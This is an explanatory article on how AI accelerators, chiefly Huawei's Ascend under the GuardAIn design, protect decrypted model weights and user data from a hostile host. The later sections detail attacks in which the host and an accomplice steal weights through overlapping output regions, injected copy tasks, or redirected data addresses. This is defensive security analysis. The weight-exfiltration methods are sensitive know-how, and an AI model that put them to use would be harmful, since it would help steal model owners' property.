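# How AI accelerators keep decrypted data out of the host's reach

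## Why decrypted data on an accelerator is exposed to its host

An AI accelerator is a chip specialised for the arithmetic of neural networks. Graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best-known kind. Others include neural processing units (NPUs), Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Graphcore's intelligence processing units (IPUs). In a data centre, an accelerator usually sits inside an ordinary server, its host, and receives work over PCI Express (PCIe), the standard connection for add-in devices. "Host" here means the server's processor, operating system, drivers and hypervisor, the software that splits one machine into several virtual ones.

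Confidential computing for accelerators tries to let the chip work on secret model weights or private user data without revealing either to the host that sends it work. Encryption protects the data on its way to the chip, but the chip computes on plaintext. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2025), a security study of NVIDIA's GPUs, points out that code and data have to be unencrypted in the GPU's own memory while a job runs. Anyone who can access that memory during the job can read them, and on an ordinary machine that includes the host.

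### The ordinary arrangement

*GUARDAIN* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues), which presents a confidential-computing design for Huawei's Ascend NPU, illustrates the division of labour between host and accelerator with a program that multiplies two matrices. Host software reserves space in the accelerator's memory for the compiled multiplication routine, the two inputs, the output and a workspace for intermediate values. It copies the routine and the inputs across PCIe, writes tasks into a queue (copy in, multiply, copy out) and collects the product. A language model needs far more tasks, but they follow the same pattern. Because host software chooses the addresses and writes the commands, it can locate the routine and all the data.

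The host can also access the accelerator's memory directly. A PCIe device offers windows onto its memory and control registers through its base address registers (BARs), and the host can read and write through these windows much as it does its own memory. According to Gu and colleagues, host administrators can freely read and change device memory this way on an NVIDIA GPU in normal mode. Data is also exposed in transit between the host and the GPU. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on the theft of model weights, describes these transfers in production inference as unencrypted and regular in structure, which helps an eavesdropper work out what is being sent.

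Bulk data travels by direct memory access (DMA). A processor core sets the source, destination and length of a transfer, and a copy engine moves the data without the core handling each word. Because a device with DMA could otherwise overwrite anything, computers put an input–output memory management unit (IOMMU), which Arm calls an SMMU, in its path to translate and check the addresses it uses. Arm's *Learn the Architecture* (2023) lists the unit's services as translation, protection and isolation of one device from another. According to the same document, the unit handles requests coming from the device but not requests going to it, which limits the protection it offers here.

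An SMMU in its usual place protects the host's memory from the accelerator, but protecting the accelerator's memory from the host requires a check on the accelerator's side of PCIe, controlled by something other than host software. Huawei's Ascend chip has its own SMMU there. Locking a region of accelerator memory means removing the host's access to it, and unlocking the region means restoring that access.

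Blocking only the host's processor would not be enough to protect decrypted data, because host software could also reach it through other devices it controls. *Tessera* (2026), a design for small devices whose NPU shares main memory with the processor, considers an attack in which a compromised operating system programs another peripheral to copy decrypted weights out of the NPU's on-chip memory. To block this attack, it uses an SMMU rule that allows only the NPU's own DMA traffic to reach that memory.

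### Who is attacking whom

A rented accelerator involves three parties. The model owner has spent heavily on the model's weights and wants to keep them secret. The data owner sends in prompts or training records that may contain health data or business secrets. The cloud operator owns the machines and runs the software on them. Dhar and colleagues assume that no party trusts either of the others, though a company that sells access to its own model on its own servers is both model owner and cloud operator.

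*Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2022) assumes an attacker who controls the whole host software stack, including the hypervisor, and has physical access to the server. This attacker can read or alter data in operating system buffers and on the PCIe link, tamper with device memory through a base address register (BAR), or redirect the accelerator's reads to host memory the attacker chooses. For NVIDIA's GPUs, Gu and colleagues assume the attacker can also flash firmware, move a GPU from one virtual machine to another and remove it from its slot.

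An intruder who has taken over the hypervisor, or a dishonest administrator, has the same software powers as a rogue cloud company.

The Huawei, Graphcore and NVIDIA threat models exclude denial of service, since whoever runs the host can always switch the machine off. Dhar and colleagues also exclude side channels, such as timing, and Vaswani and colleagues exclude most of them. Gu and colleagues exclude attackers who open the chip package to probe the memory inside, because they consider this difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

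Some attacks corrupt the metadata that locates secret data in memory, rather than the data itself. In *SoK*, a survey of 51 protected accelerator designs for the 2026 Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS), Wang, Huang and colleagues describe a host that supplies a false page table or buffer address, so that the protection covers the wrong region. The chip could then perform every protection step correctly and still leave the real data exposed.

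### Encryption, isolation and attestation

Huawei's, Graphcore's and NVIDIA's designs all use AES-GCM, a method that hides data and also detects changes to it. Dworkin, in *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation*, the US standard, specifies it as authenticated encryption with associated data, meaning that some fields can travel in the clear and still fall under the integrity check. The sender takes a secret key K and a nonce N, a value for one-time use that some papers call an IV, and encrypts block i of the plaintext as

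Cᵢ = Pᵢ ⊕ E(K, N, i)

where E is the AES cipher applied to the nonce and a block counter, and ⊕ adds the two values bit by bit without carrying. The sender then computes a tag over the result. The receiver recomputes the tag and rejects the message if the two differ.

If a nonce repeats under one key, the E terms are identical in both messages and cancel, so Cᵢ ⊕ Cᵢ′ = Pᵢ ⊕ Pᵢ′. Someone who knows one plaintext can then read the other, and repeated nonces also help an attacker forge tags. Vaswani and colleagues call reuse "catastrophic". Short tags are easier to guess, and NIST, the US standards institute, is revising the standard and will drop tags shorter than 96 bits. Nonces also help prevent replay, because a receiver that expects them in sequence will refuse an old message even if its tag is valid.

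Encryption protects data in transit. To protect data in use, processor makers offer trusted execution environments (TEEs), which use hardware to isolate code and data even from the machine's administrator. The common form in clouds is the confidential VM, a virtual machine that runs inside a processor's TEE. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a confidential VM's memory as encrypted with keys that the hypervisor and host operating system never hold. The trust boundary separates components that may read plaintext from those that may not, and the confidential VM is the only part of the host inside it.

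Ordinary devices are also outside the VM's trust boundary and cannot use DMA on its private memory. Software in the VM therefore encrypts outgoing data and puts the ciphertext in a bounce buffer, an area of unprotected host memory where the device can fetch it. This works for a disk or network card, which only stores or forwards the data, but an accelerator has to decrypt the data to compute on it. The trust boundary must therefore include the accelerator.

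Two kinds of encryption can protect data on its way to the accelerator. Link encryption protects traffic between the two ends of a connection. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) presents the PCIe version, called IDE, as part of a way to avoid bounce buffers. End-to-end encryption keeps data encrypted all the way from its owner to the accelerator, so the host carries only ciphertext. Neither kind controls who can read accelerator memory after the chip has decrypted the data.

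The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for the protection to hold. It varies widely between designs. In Dhar and colleagues' design, it includes the NPU and nothing on the host. In NVIDIA's, it includes the GPU, a confidential VM and the GPU driver inside that VM. Wang and colleagues count 1.4 million lines of code in NVIDIA's kernel driver, of which 9,612 serve confidential computing. Line counts are a crude measure of risk, but 1.4 million lines are too many to check by hand.

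A remote data owner cannot see whether the chip locks its memory, or whether there is a chip at all, so the owner relies on attestation for evidence. The accelerator hashes its firmware and configuration, then signs the hashes with a key derived from a secret it has held since manufacture. The owner checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and the hashes against known good values, and only then releases the decryption keys. Without this step, an attacker could route the job to a software emulator, which would accept the keys and decrypt everything. Wang and colleagues surveyed designs that included 44 accelerator devices and found that 34 had no attestation. They credit only Huawei, Graphcore and NVIDIA with complete mechanisms.

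### The order of steps

Once the owner has verified the chip, the data's safety depends on the order of operations. According to Dhar and colleagues, the central requirement is that the host lose access before decryption begins and not regain access to the results until the chip has encrypted them. The full sequence also includes confirming that the host's access has ended and scrubbing memory, which means overwriting it so that none of its earlier content remains readable.

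| Step | What the host could read if this step and the next changed places |
|---|---|
| 1. Ciphertext arrives | Nothing secret, although the chip would now have to fetch the ciphertext itself. |
| 2. Host access ends | Plaintext, later in the job, through any route that stayed open after a premature confirmation. |
| 3. The chip confirms that access has ended | Freshly decrypted weights and inputs, through a route that had not yet closed. |
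| 4. The chip decrypts and checks the tags | Nothing useful, because the chip would be computing on ciphertext. |
| 5. The chip computes | The results in plaintext, because encryption would have run before there were any results to encrypt. |
| 6. The chip encrypts the results | Any plaintext copy of the results that encryption left behind after the scrub. |
| 7. The chip scrubs leftovers | Weights, inputs and intermediate values from the finished job. |
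| 8. Host access returns | There is no next step. |

Some of these steps can be reordered safely. An accelerator can block the host's access before the ciphertext arrives, as Graphcore's does. Computing before decrypting only produces meaningless output. Starting work on decrypted material before checking its authentication tags is more dangerous, because the chip may run code that the host has altered while secrets are already in memory.

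Confirming that a mapping has been removed is probably the easiest step to get wrong. An SMMU caches recent translations, so a mapping can keep working for a while after software deletes it from the table. A DMA transfer may also already be under way. The Ascend prototype therefore waits to decrypt until the memory manager has acknowledged the removal, and Graphcore's controller first makes sure that no reads or writes are still in progress.

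Memory must be scrubbed when a job is interrupted as well as when it finishes normally. *Tessera* describes an attacker who halts a job just after decryption and schedules another task, whose normal output then includes the leftover plaintext. To prevent this, the design uses hardware that fills the memory with zeros before the switch between tasks can complete. A crash or forced reset creates the same risk, because restoring access afterward without a scrub skips step 7.

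The order applies to each region of memory separately, so a chip can return a buffer of encrypted results while the weights stay locked for the next request.

### Mechanisms that enforce it

Wang and colleagues sort the defences in the 51 designs they examine into access control, memory encryption and attestation. Access control carries out steps 2, 3 and 8. Its location depends largely on where the memory is. Of the 34 designs for accelerators separate from the processor, 26 place a control on the accelerator itself. The other 17 designs are for chips that combine the two, and 11 of them rely on the processor's most privileged firmware.

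Memory encryption protects data where an access check cannot, such as in a memory chip that an attacker is probing. Wang and colleagues count 30 of the 51 designs as open to some physical attacks because they lack it. They rate the danger as minimal for high-bandwidth memory stacked inside the accelerator's package, but real for separate memory chips on the board. Encryption does not replace locking, because an engine that decrypts on every permitted read will also decrypt for the host if the chip still permits the host's reads.

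Encrypting an accelerator's memory can also slow it down. Processors typically encrypt memory in 64-byte blocks, while accelerators read kilobytes or megabytes at a time. Wang and colleagues simulated an NPU running language models with 1.1 to 9 billion parameters, and found that reconciling the two sizes added 48 to 73 per cent to the time before the first output token and 40 to 45 per cent to the generation that followed. The simulations used assumed encryption delays, so the results are better read as a warning against carelessly combining small encryption blocks with large reads than as an estimate of the slowdown on a real chip.

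Accelerators have three main ways to block the host's access to memory before it holds decrypted data. Huawei's prototype locks the memory that already holds the ciphertext, then decrypts the data in place. Graphcore's IPU decrypts data on its way into on-chip memory that the host cannot address at any point during the job. NVIDIA's GPUs keep a permanently protected region of memory, and their copy engines decrypt data moving into it from shared memory and encrypt data moving back out.

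Decrypting in place needs no second buffer for the plaintext, which helps when a model's weights fill most of the accelerator's memory. But the host may read those addresses while they hold ciphertext and must be blocked once they hold plaintext, so the protection depends entirely on the chip changing the host's access at the right time.

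## Huawei Ascend: locking memory, then decrypting it in place

GuardAIn, a design for Huawei's Ascend 910A chip, decrypts model weights and user data in place. *ASCEND-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) described a first version, and Dhar and colleagues presented the finished one at the 2025 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. The design leaves the whole host outside the trusted computing base and needs no new hardware. The prototype consists of about 2,000 lines of changes to the chip's firmware and the software around it.

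The largest model tested, the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, takes up 28.2 GB of the 910A's 32 GB of memory, so a second copy of the weights would not fit.

### The parts of the chip involved

The 910A contains several processors of its own. Its 32 AI Cores do the neural-network arithmetic. Four general-purpose Arm cores, called AI CPUs, have built-in AES instructions, so GuardAIn uses them for encryption and decryption. A task scheduler, part hardware and part firmware, reads the tasks queued by the host and assigns each to a core. A separate control CPU boots a minimal Linux and runs the memory manager.

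Host software uses the chip's memory as an extension of its own address space. Each access crosses PCIe and passes through the chip's SMMU, which allows it only if the SMMU has an entry for the address. Only the memory manager controls those entries, and it locks a region by removing that region's entries. Because the SMMU checks all PCIe transfers from the host, the lock should also stop the host from reaching the region through another device in the server. Debugging commands could bypass the SMMU because they make the chip itself report its memory contents, so the control CPU blocks them.

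Before any data arrives, the model owner and the data owner each agree on a secret key with the chip, K_M for the model owner and K_D for the data owner. They use a Diffie–Hellman exchange, which lets two parties derive a shared key over a connection that others can read. During the exchange, the chip also sends signed evidence of its firmware version. The chip stores both keys in a hardware security module, and neither owner learns the other's key.

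### Multiplying two encrypted matrices

In the matrix program described earlier, the model owner supplies the compiled multiplication routine, encrypted under K_M. The data owner supplies the input matrices, M1 and M2, encrypted under K_D. The chip must return their product, M3, encrypted under K_D.

1. Host software reserves memory on the chip as before and copies in the encrypted routine. It builds the list of tasks from an unencrypted description of the model's layers. The host therefore learns the structure of the model, although the model owner can replace the layer names with random strings.
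2. The host copies the encrypted M1 and M2 across PCIe and puts an execute command in the task queue. Up to this point it can read and overwrite all of this memory, but the routine and the matrices are ciphertext.
3. The task scheduler intercepts the command and signals the memory manager, which calls an unmap function. This removes the SMMU entries for the routine, the inputs, the output and the workspace. The host also loses access to the task queue, so it can no longer edit the tasks.
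4. The task scheduler and a program on the AI CPUs check that the tasks and the routine are the ones the two owners approved. The AI CPUs decrypt the routine as part of this check.
5. The task scheduler starts the AES-GCM program on the AI CPUs. The program checks the tags on M1 and M2 and writes the plaintext over the ciphertext, at the same addresses.
6. The AI Cores run the routine. M3 now exists in plaintext, in memory that the host cannot reach.
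7. The AI CPUs encrypt M3 under K_D, again in place, and the memory manager restores the host's access to that region.
8. The host copies the encrypted M3 into its own memory, from where it can send it on to the data owner.
9. The AI CPUs overwrite M1 and M2 with zeros.
10. The memory manager restores the host's access to the input regions, and the host can load the next pair of matrices.

The order of the last four steps can vary. In Dhar and colleagues' diagram of repeated queries, the scrub comes before the copy, and the chip unlocks the inputs and the output together. Either order is safe, because M1 and M2 stay locked until they contain only zeros and M3 stays locked until it contains ciphertext.

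The AES-GCM program is part of the chip's firmware, so the evidence that the owners check before agreeing on keys also covers it. If the host supplied the program instead, it could substitute one that reported success but left M3 in plaintext.

### Why decryption cannot start early

The task scheduler and the memory manager are separate parts of the chip, so a request from the scheduler does not guarantee that the memory is locked. The scheduler sends its request through shared memory that the host cannot access. The memory manager removes the mappings and then sends back an acknowledgement. The scheduler waits for this acknowledgement before it begins verification and schedules decryption. If the unmapping fails, the chip aborts the run while the data is still encrypted.

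The host cannot directly restore its own access after the acknowledgement, because only the task scheduler may call the three GuardAIn functions that change the SMMU's entries (map, unmap and remap). The host communicates with the scheduler by queuing tasks. An execute command triggers the lock and then decryption, and the end of the model's run triggers encryption and then the unlock. The host has no command that unlocks an address of its choice.

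Exactly what the memory manager acknowledges also matters. Dhar and colleagues say that unmapping removes the SMMU's entries and blocks the host, but they do not say whether the memory manager also waits for the SMMU to discard cached translations, or for transfers already under way to finish.

Unlocking the output requires a similar confirmation. The chip's completion queue records whether each operation succeeded or failed. The scheduler requests the unlock only after the queue shows that all the AI CPU operations have succeeded, including encryption of the results. Scrubbing also runs on the AI CPUs, so the same rule should keep the input regions locked until they have been overwritten with zeros.

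Dhar and colleagues are less consistent about which component sends the unlock signal. In their security analysis, the task scheduler sends it. Elsewhere, the encryption program does, signalling the control CPU in one passage and "the NPU driver" in another. "The NPU driver" more likely means the memory manager, which runs on the chip and which the paper also calls a driver, than the driver on the host, which the attacker controls. In the 2024 version, the task scheduler sends the signal and also stores the address and length of the input, so that the chip can clear that memory afterwards.

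### What happens if the host interrupts

A hostile host can send interrupts to the chip and could try to time them to make it skip a step. Dhar and colleagues consider two places where this might work.

The host could try to exploit the gap between locking and decryption. If it interrupts the memory manager while the manager is still removing mappings, the manager does not send its acknowledgement. The scheduler therefore does not start decryption, and the host can read only the ciphertext it delivered. If the interrupt comes after the acknowledgement, the host has already lost access and cannot regain it, so it can delay the run but cannot read the plaintext.

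The other is the gap between computation and unlocking, when M3 exists in plaintext. The host could interrupt the encryption program in the hope that the chip will unlock M3 anyway. If it does, the completion queue does not report success, so the scheduler does not request the unlock and M3 stays locked. An interrupt after encryption only delays the delivery of ciphertext.

Dhar and colleagues call this property atomic, though the word usually describes a sequence that nothing can interrupt. Here the host can interrupt the sequence, but whenever it does, the data is either encrypted or locked. This design lets the host stall the chip indefinitely, but denial of service is outside the threat model.

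The argument for the second gap depends on the host being unable to forge entries in the completion queue, which host software normally reads to follow a job's progress. Dhar and colleagues state that the host cannot access the memory that carries messages between the scheduler and the memory manager, but they do not say the same about the completion queue. If the queue is in the memory that the chip locks in step 3, the host cannot write to it during a run. If it is elsewhere, it needs its own protection.

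### Keeping weights locked between queries

A chatbot uses the same weights for every query, while the prompts and answers change. With GuardAIn, the chip therefore locks and decrypts the weights, the compiled routines and their workspace only once, and keeps them locked until the host unloads the model or the chip resets. It repeats the full cycle for the input and output regions with each query.

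The memory holding inputs and outputs has to be unlocked and relocked for each query because the host writes the inputs and reads the outputs. The host doesn't need to access the weights again after loading them. Unlocking them between queries would mean encrypting or erasing many gigabytes, then locking and decrypting them again before the next query.

The workspace stays locked along with the weights, and the per-query scrub clears only the input, so intermediate values from one query may remain in the workspace during the next. The host cannot read them there, and the chip clears both the model's memory and the inputs when the session ends.

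Dhar and colleagues are less clear about what happens if the host forces a reset instead of ending the session properly. They require the chip to encrypt or erase locked memory before unlocking it, and they say the weights stay locked until a reset, but they do not describe what erases the weights when one occurs. This leaves open the risk, mentioned earlier, that a forced reset restores access without erasing the memory first.

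### What locking and encryption cost

The prototype locks memory in 4 KB pages. Dhar and colleagues measured 2.47 microseconds to map or unmap one page. Larger regions took less time per page. A region of 1,124 KB, or 281 pages, took about 485 microseconds, which is 1.7 microseconds per page.

Locking a large model's memory takes several seconds. Llama-2-7B has about 7 billion parameters stored in two bytes each, so its weights occupy about 14 GB, or 3.4 million pages of 4,096 bytes. At 1.7 to 2.47 microseconds per page, locking them all should take between 6 and 8 seconds, and Dhar and colleagues report about 7. They describe what they timed as "mapping and remapping", which could mean one operation or two, but the 7 seconds probably covers only one because it matches the estimate for locking alone.

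Much larger pages nearly eliminate this cost. Dhar and colleagues give a figure of about 15 microseconds for a page of 1 GB.

| Page size | Pages needed for 14 GB | Time per page | Time to lock the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 KB | 3.4 million | 1.7 to 2.47 microseconds | 6 to 8 seconds (about 7 reported) |
| 1 GB | 14 | about 15 microseconds | about 0.2 milliseconds |

The drawback is that the chip has to lock or unlock a whole page at once. The weights could not share a page with an input or output buffer, because unlocking the buffer would expose the weights. Giving each buffer its own 1 GB page would use up a noticeable part of a 32 GB memory. Using large pages for the weights and small ones for the buffers would probably work better.

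Decryption also takes time. The four AI CPUs together reached 6.1 GB per second when working on 1 KB at a time. On larger pieces they competed for cache, and their combined speed fell to about 1.6 GB per second, roughly that of a single core. GuardAIn therefore gives them 1 KB pieces. Decrypting 14 GB would take 2.3 seconds at the higher speed and almost 9 seconds at the lower. Locking takes almost no time with large pages, so decryption becomes the main part of the set-up time.

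Dhar and colleagues also timed the whole set-up for GPT-Neo-125M, a language model with 125 million parameters. Locking, verification and decryption added 0.17 seconds, or 50 to 71 per cent of the loading time, depending on the input length. Llama-2-7B has 56 times as many parameters, and scaling the added time by that factor gives 9.5 seconds. This is roughly consistent with the separate figures of 7 seconds for locking and 2.3 seconds for decryption at the higher speed, which total 9.3 seconds. By comparison, loading an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model took up to 26 seconds.

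Protecting an individual query takes much less time. If each token of a prompt takes 4 or 8 bytes, 2,000 tokens fill two to four small pages, which the chip can lock in about 10 microseconds or less. Decrypting a batch of input takes around 100 microseconds, while the model's computation takes several milliseconds. The AI CPUs can also decrypt the next batch while the AI Cores work on the current one.

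GuardAIn's relative overhead is highest for a small model with short prompts. On GPT-Neo-125M, it added 16.03 per cent to inference time with 50 input tokens, 5.34 per cent with 500 and 0.91 per cent with 2,000. The percentage falls because decryption work grows in proportion to the prompt's length, while the model's own computation grows with the square of that length. On Llama models with 7, 8 and 13 billion parameters, the highest overhead at any length tested was about 0.07 per cent. The protected models gave the same answers as the unprotected ones.

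In training, the overhead was 0.16 per cent for a language model with 162 million parameters, and far less for an image classifier.

All the inference figures come from processing one request at a time and exclude the set-up overhead. Dhar and colleagues justify excluding it by saying that operators usually keep a model loaded. That fairly describes a busy service with a stable set of models, but an operator that starts chips on demand would incur the overhead at each start.

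### Nonces and replayed messages

Any design that uses AES-GCM needs a rule to keep nonces from repeating under one key. Neither the 2024 version nor the 2025 paper mentions nonces or discusses replay.

Such a rule matters more than usual in GuardAIn because the data owner encrypts prompts with K_D and the chip encrypts results with the same key. If both sides numbered their messages from zero and used the numbers as nonces, the first prompt and the first result would share a nonce, and a host that guessed the prompt could work out the corresponding part of the result. Using a separate key for each direction would prevent this, as would dividing the possible nonces between the two sides.

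Unless the chip checks for repeats, the host can replay encrypted messages, since it handles all of them and can keep copies. It can make the chip process an old prompt as often as it likes, and in training it could skew the model by repeatedly feeding in the same examples. The host still cannot read the prompt or the new result, provided the chip uses a fresh nonce.

The host could also answer a new question with an old result. Unless something in the message tied the result to its question, the data owner's software would find a valid tag and display the wrong answer. GuardAIn derives new keys for each session, so the host can replay only messages from the same session, but a chatbot session may contain many questions.

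The prototype may handle all of this correctly. Outsiders cannot check, because Huawei has not published the code.

### One user, one chip

GuardAIn supports one tenant at a time, so two models cannot share a chip, and neither can two users of the same model. Dhar and colleagues explain that a dishonest model owner could conspire with one user and write a model that copies another user's data into the accomplice's output. The chip would then encrypt that output with the accomplice's key and release it as usual. To prevent this, the chip would have to record which user owns each memory page and track how data moves between pages. Host software currently sets up and manages the chip's page table, and Dhar and colleagues say this job would have to move to the chip.

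The GuardAIn paper argues that the restriction matters little, because a large language model fills most of a chip anyway. That is a good reason not to put two models on one chip, but it does not apply to two users of one model. Commercial services usually process requests from many users in a single batch, so that the chip can read the weights once for all of them. GuardAIn rules this out, and its overhead of less than 0.1 per cent on a single request does not include the lost throughput. Changing users could also be slow, because ending a session clears the model along with the inputs, and the next user would apparently have to wait for the full set-up.

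The symposium published its reviewers' assessment with the paper. The reviewers called the lack of support for several tenants "a significant drawback for cloud settings". They also noted that the code would not be public, that the tests used relatively small models, and that other NPUs might need hardware changes to support the design. Dhar and colleagues acknowledged the lack of multi-tenant support and conceded that some other chips might need new hardware, but they did not respond to the point about the code. Unpublished code is common in this field. Of the 51 designs that Wang and colleagues surveyed, only 12 had public code.

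Dhar and colleagues replied that running larger models is "primarily an engineering effort" and would not change the design. This is hard to accept given the limits they report. The 13-billion-parameter model already ran out of memory on inputs longer than 2,000 tokens, so a much larger model would have to be split across several chips. In the paper, they say this needs "significant design changes", because the chips would have to encrypt the data they send each other. The links between 910A chips carry 480 gigabits per second, about ten times the AI CPUs' peak encryption speed.

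The security analysis is informal. Dhar and colleagues explain why each attack they consider fails, but they do not prove that the sequence holds in every state the chip can reach. A proof would have to cover the chip's own Linux kernel, memory manager, scheduler firmware and encryption program. Excluding the host keeps millions of lines of code out of the trusted computing base, but these four components remain in it, and a bug in any of them could break the order of steps without the host having to defeat the encryption.

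In a later white paper on computing security, Huawei (2025) describes a confidential-computing system for its Ascend chips called an "NPU TEE". Like the prototype, it treats the NPU as the trust boundary and keeps the host out of the NPU's private memory. It goes beyond the prototype by adding a component that isolates this memory, and the chip clears the memory before switching users.

Huawei is also combining Ascend chips with a TEE on the host's processor, an approach GuardAIn was designed to avoid. Kunpeng's *Feature Updates*, release notes for software that runs on Huawei's Arm server processors, list support for Ascend inference inside confidential containers, which rely on the processor's isolation. Like the prototype, this support covers inference on a single card.

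## Huawei Ascend: stopping the host from leaking data through commands

Locking memory stops the host from reading plaintext directly. But in GuardAIn, host software still decides where the model, the inputs and the output go in the chip's memory, and it writes the list of tasks the chip runs. A hostile host can misuse either power to get secret data into the output region, which the chip later unlocks.

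### Two ways to get weights into the output

The chip encrypts the output with the data owner's key, K_D, before unlocking it, so a host acting alone would get only ciphertext. Both attacks below therefore need an accomplice who holds K_D. This is probably easy to arrange, because a cloud operator could sign up as a customer of a service that runs on its own machines.

In one attack, the host declares an output region that overlaps the model. In Dhar and colleagues' example, which uses simplified addresses, the matrix program's multiplication routine starts at 0x20, the inputs M1 and M2 at 0xf1 and 0xf3, and the product M3 at 0xf5. If the host declares that M3 starts at 0x20, the chip treats the routine's memory as output.

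With a language model, the host would place the output over the weights. One pass through the model produces only a list of scores for the possible next tokens, which would overwrite just the start of a large region. Even while locking, encrypting and unlocking in the right order, the chip would encrypt the whole region with K_D, including the remaining weights, and make it available for the accomplice to decrypt.

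In the other attack, the regions don't overlap, but the host adds a task that copies weights into the output region before the chip encrypts it. Removing the host's SMMU entries does not prevent this, because the copy takes place inside the chip.

### Refusing overlapping regions

To block the overlap attack, the on-chip memory manager records every region the host allocates and its transfer direction (to the device, from the device, or both). It refuses any request to allocate or remap memory already in use. Dhar and colleagues call this rule memory exclusivity.

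A region of length m starting at address a overlaps a region of length n starting at address b when

a < b + n and b < a + m

The rule therefore has to cover partial overlaps as well as identical addresses. It must also compare whole pages, because unlocking an output buffer exposes everything else on its page. Dhar and colleagues do not say whether the memory manager compares pages or bytes.

They also do not explain how the memory manager treats regions declared as bidirectional. If the host could load the model into such a region and then name the same region as the output, the memory manager would have no second allocation to refuse. It would instead have to prevent the model's region from being used as output, whatever direction the host had declared.

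### Approving the list of tasks

Blocking the added copy task requires checking the tasks themselves. Each task runs a compiled routine, called an operator binary, and contains the address where that binary starts. The host could add, remove or reorder tasks, or change a start address so that a task runs a different binary.

GuardAIn's defence, called task attestation, relies on message authentication codes (MACs). A MAC, such as an AES-GCM tag, is a short checksum that only someone with the secret key can compute.

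The matrix program has three tasks (copy in, multiply, copy out), which run the binaries B₁, B₂ and B₃. The protocol works as follows, with ‖ meaning that one value follows another:

1. The model owner computes a MAC for each binary, mᵢ = MAC(K_M, Bᵢ), and then a MAC over their sequence, S = MAC(K_M, m₁ ‖ m₂ ‖ m₃). The host receives the encrypted model and S, and the data owner receives S.
2. The host chooses a start address for each binary. In Dhar and colleagues' example, the list of addresses is PC = (0x10, 0x20, 0x30). The host writes these addresses into the tasks and sends PC to the data owner.
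3. The data owner computes P₁ = MAC(K_D, PC) and P₂ = MAC(K_D, S), and sends both to the host.
4. The host queues the execute command together with P₁. The chip locks the memory and the task queue.
5. The task scheduler reads the start addresses from the locked queue and computes their MAC under K_D. It aborts the run if the result differs from P₁.
6. The scheduler starts the AES-GCM program on the AI CPUs, and the host supplies P₁, P₂ and PC to it. The program confirms that P₁ matches the scheduler's check. It then decrypts the binary at each address in PC and checks that binary's MAC.
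7. The program computes the sequence MAC again from the binaries it found, giving S′. It checks that MAC(K_D, S′) equals P₂, and only then decrypts the weights.

P₁ ties the tasks to a list of addresses, and P₂ ties the binaries at those addresses to the order that the model owner approved. The data owner cannot tell whether the addresses are right, but does not need to, because the AI CPUs check what is stored there.

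The protocol also has to work when the data owner colludes with the host and will approve any list of addresses. Suppose the host adds a fourth task that reuses the model owner's copy-out binary, B₃, to copy weights into the output. The data owner computes P₁ over all four addresses, so the scheduler's check succeeds, and the check on each binary succeeds because B₃ is genuine. But the AI CPUs compute MAC(K_M, m₁ ‖ m₂ ‖ m₃ ‖ m₃), and the data owner cannot produce a matching P₂ without K_M, so the chip aborts while the weights are still encrypted.

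| What the host changes | What stops it |
|---|---|
| Adds, removes or reorders tasks | The check on P₁, or the check on P₂ if the data owner is an accomplice |
| Replaces a binary with its own code | The MAC of that binary |
| Swaps two genuine binaries | The check on P₂ |
| Edits the tasks after the execute command | The lock on the task queue |
| Changes the address of a task's data | Nothing in the protocol as described |

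Training needs a longer list of tasks because the chip runs the model forward, works backward to find how each weight should change, and then updates the weights. The model owner compiles all three stages into one graph in advance, and the chip verifies the tasks for each stage.

Dhar and colleagues' diagram of repeated queries shows task attestation happening only once, when the model loads, but their description of the firmware suggests that part of it happens more often. The scheduler records all tasks submitted since the last run ended and checks their start addresses when it receives an execute command. Repeating this check for every query would stop the host from adding a task after the first query. The binaries would not need another check because they stay locked between queries.

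### Why the lock comes before the check

If the chip checked the tasks before locking the queue, the host could submit the approved list, wait for the chip to accept it and then change a start address, so the chip would run a list it had never checked.

This is a common flaw called time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU). MITRE's *Time-of-check Time-of-use (TOCTOU) Race Condition* defines it as checking a resource's state before using it, when that state can change in between and invalidate the check. GuardAIn prevents this by starting verification only after the memory manager has confirmed the lock. One sentence in Dhar and colleagues' security analysis could be read as putting the lock after attestation, but their description of the implementation clearly puts it first.

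Decryption could have the same gap. If a program reads the ciphertext once to check its tag and again to decrypt it, a host with access to the memory could change the ciphertext between reads. Locking the memory first prevents this too.

Another way to close the gap is to make checking and locking a single operation. *FAARM* (Hasan, 2025) proposes this for the firmware that an untrusted operating system normally loads onto Arm's Mali GPUs. The processor's most privileged software would verify the firmware, lock its memory and authorise it to run, so the operating system could not replace it between those steps. Hasan tested the idea only in a software emulation, so the results are weak evidence that real hardware would enforce it.

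TOCTOU flaws also occur in ordinary AI infrastructure. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which gives software containers access to GPUs, had one that could let a malicious container image reach the host's files, according to NIST's *CVE-2024-0132 Detail*. NVIDIA issued a fix in September 2024, but The Hacker News (2025) reported that the security company Trend Micro later found it incomplete.

### Data addresses are not in the MACs

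A task contains the start address of its binary and the addresses of its workspace and of the data the binary will use. None of GuardAIn's MACs cover the workspace and data addresses. The host writes these addresses before the execute command, and the lock prevents the host from changing them only after that command.

By changing an address, a host and a dishonest data owner could steal weights without adding a task. Suppose a model includes the multiplication M3 = M1 × M2, and the data owner supplies M2. The host changes the address of M1 to point to a block of weights, W. The data owner sends the identity matrix, I, as M2, which leaves any matrix it multiplies unchanged. The chip computes W × I = W, encrypts the result with K_D and releases it. Every MAC still matches, and the output region doesn't overlap any other region.

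A real language model would pass the result through many more layers, making the weights harder to recover, but the host could redirect those layers' inputs too. The prototype may check data addresses in some way that Dhar and colleagues do not describe. If it doesn't, this flaw is more serious than the limitations they list, because it would allow the kind of theft that task attestation is meant to prevent.

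Adding the data addresses to P₁ would not be enough, because a dishonest data owner would approve them. The model owner would have to approve them under K_M, but the host doesn't choose them until it loads the model. The model owner could instead approve relative locations, such as "the output of the previous layer", which the chip would convert into addresses. Graphcore's compiler determines the whole job before the host receives it.

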